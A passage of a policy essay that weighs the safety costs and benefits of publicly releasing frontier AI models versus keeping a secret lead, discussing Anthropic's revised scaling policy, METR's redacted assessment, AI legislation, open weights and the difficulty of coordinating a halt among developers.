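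The evidence that the written promises changed is very strong, because both companies published the changes and named competitors as a reason. It is less certain what they would have done under the old promises. Anthropic had until then met its own requirements at what it called reasonable cost, so it never had to show that it would stop when stopping was expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. This distrust is a further loss, because an agreement between laboratories needs promises that people believe.

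Companies can still slow down, as OpenAI did in September 2026. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Dario Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and NVIDIA head Jensen Huang did not.

### What release gave in return

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 supports Altman's claim that safety research needs capable models, at least for everyday faults. But researchers can study a model that the public has never used. METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores and information about how it trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's.

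Release does let any researcher, including those the company did not choose, test a model and repeat others' tests. By contrast, Anthropic invited METR to make its assessment and had the right to remove non-public information from the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it contained information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky gives the same reason for closure, and Anthropic may well be right about its competitors. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for a finding on which a decision to pause might depend.

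Public use also exposes failures that testers miss, and it can make a company spend more on fixing them. OpenAI says its safety work grew significantly faster after it responded to an incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, though one company's account of its own staffing is weak evidence. An accident inside a secret laboratory might have had the same effect, but it would probably have put less pressure on competitors, who might never have heard of it.

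The gain in public and legislative attention is better documented. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act then turned parts of these voluntary policies into requirements. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the policies served as a foundation. Legislators would probably not have done this for a technology that only a few dozen people had seen. MIRI, which had no commercial interest in release, also found politicians more willing to listen after ChatGPT came out.

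It is less clear how much public release has improved safety. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and economic growth. Mother Jones reported in November that requirements for independent audits were still being developed, so groups like METR could get access only with a company's permission. Release got the public's attention, but it also created an industry that governments did not want to slow down.

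Public release mostly leaves defenders with less time to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners could repair software before criminals had a similar model because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. The same is true of cryptography. In early December 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking, eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz thought some of AI's new capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Open release has also helped some defenders, including Hugging Face, but only because attackers already had powerful tools.

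### Would anyone have used the lead well?

A lead protects people only if its holder uses it for safety work. A developer that is two years ahead and gives a tenth of that time to safety work does about ten weeks of it. A developer that is four months ahead can do the same amount by giving 60 per cent of its lead. In 2017 Yudkowsky could find no project that met his standard. Since no developer had the two-year lead his memo required, those two years can't be counted as lost safety margin.

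OpenAI had the longest lead on record, 14 months with GPT-3, and began selling access to it after about eight months. With GPT-4, it spent six months on safety but ignored its forecasters' advice to wait another six. Anthropic's unreleased models of 2026 are the closest thing yet to a secret lead. Its staff used them to speed up the company's research, and those with access to the best one told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may have exaggerated, but they were plainly not using the whole lead for safety.

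Public release was only one reason the lead shrank. Cottier guessed that publicity about GPT-3 sped rivals up by about six months. Estimates of how much ChatGPT accelerated AGI range from one week to 16 weeks. Cheaper computing and researchers changing employers would have narrowed the gap anyway. Once MIRI's main alignment research had largely failed, its plan would have lacked a safe system even with a long lead.

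This means most of the lead assumed in the plan shouldn't count as lost, but some losses don't depend on an ideal project. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, although it was an ordinary company with investors and a product to sell. The shorter tests that followed are a loss by its own earlier standard, even if automation has made up for part of it.

A longer lead would also help somewhat if the company were only fairly careful. Anthropic has promised in writing to delay if it is far enough ahead. The promise has no effect when its rivals are three months behind, or when it can't tell how far behind they are. With a clear lead of a year, Anthropic would have to keep the promise or publicly break it. Kokotajlo's objection to secrecy would be weaker if the company told the public what AI it had.

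Nobody can take back published weights, whatever their intentions. In June 2026, a government order was enough to take Anthropic's two best models away from every user, but no order could do this to GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. The shorter wait for open weights leaves much less time to discover a reason not to release them.

More developers now have to agree before anyone can stop safely. Cottier found that only OpenAI and Google's laboratories had trained a model of GPT-3's class by the end of 2020. The White House accord of September 2026 needed six companies and still left out Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nobody tried to negotiate a halt in 2020, and the two companies might well have refused, but they could have agreed to one in a single meeting, without a treaty between the United States and China.
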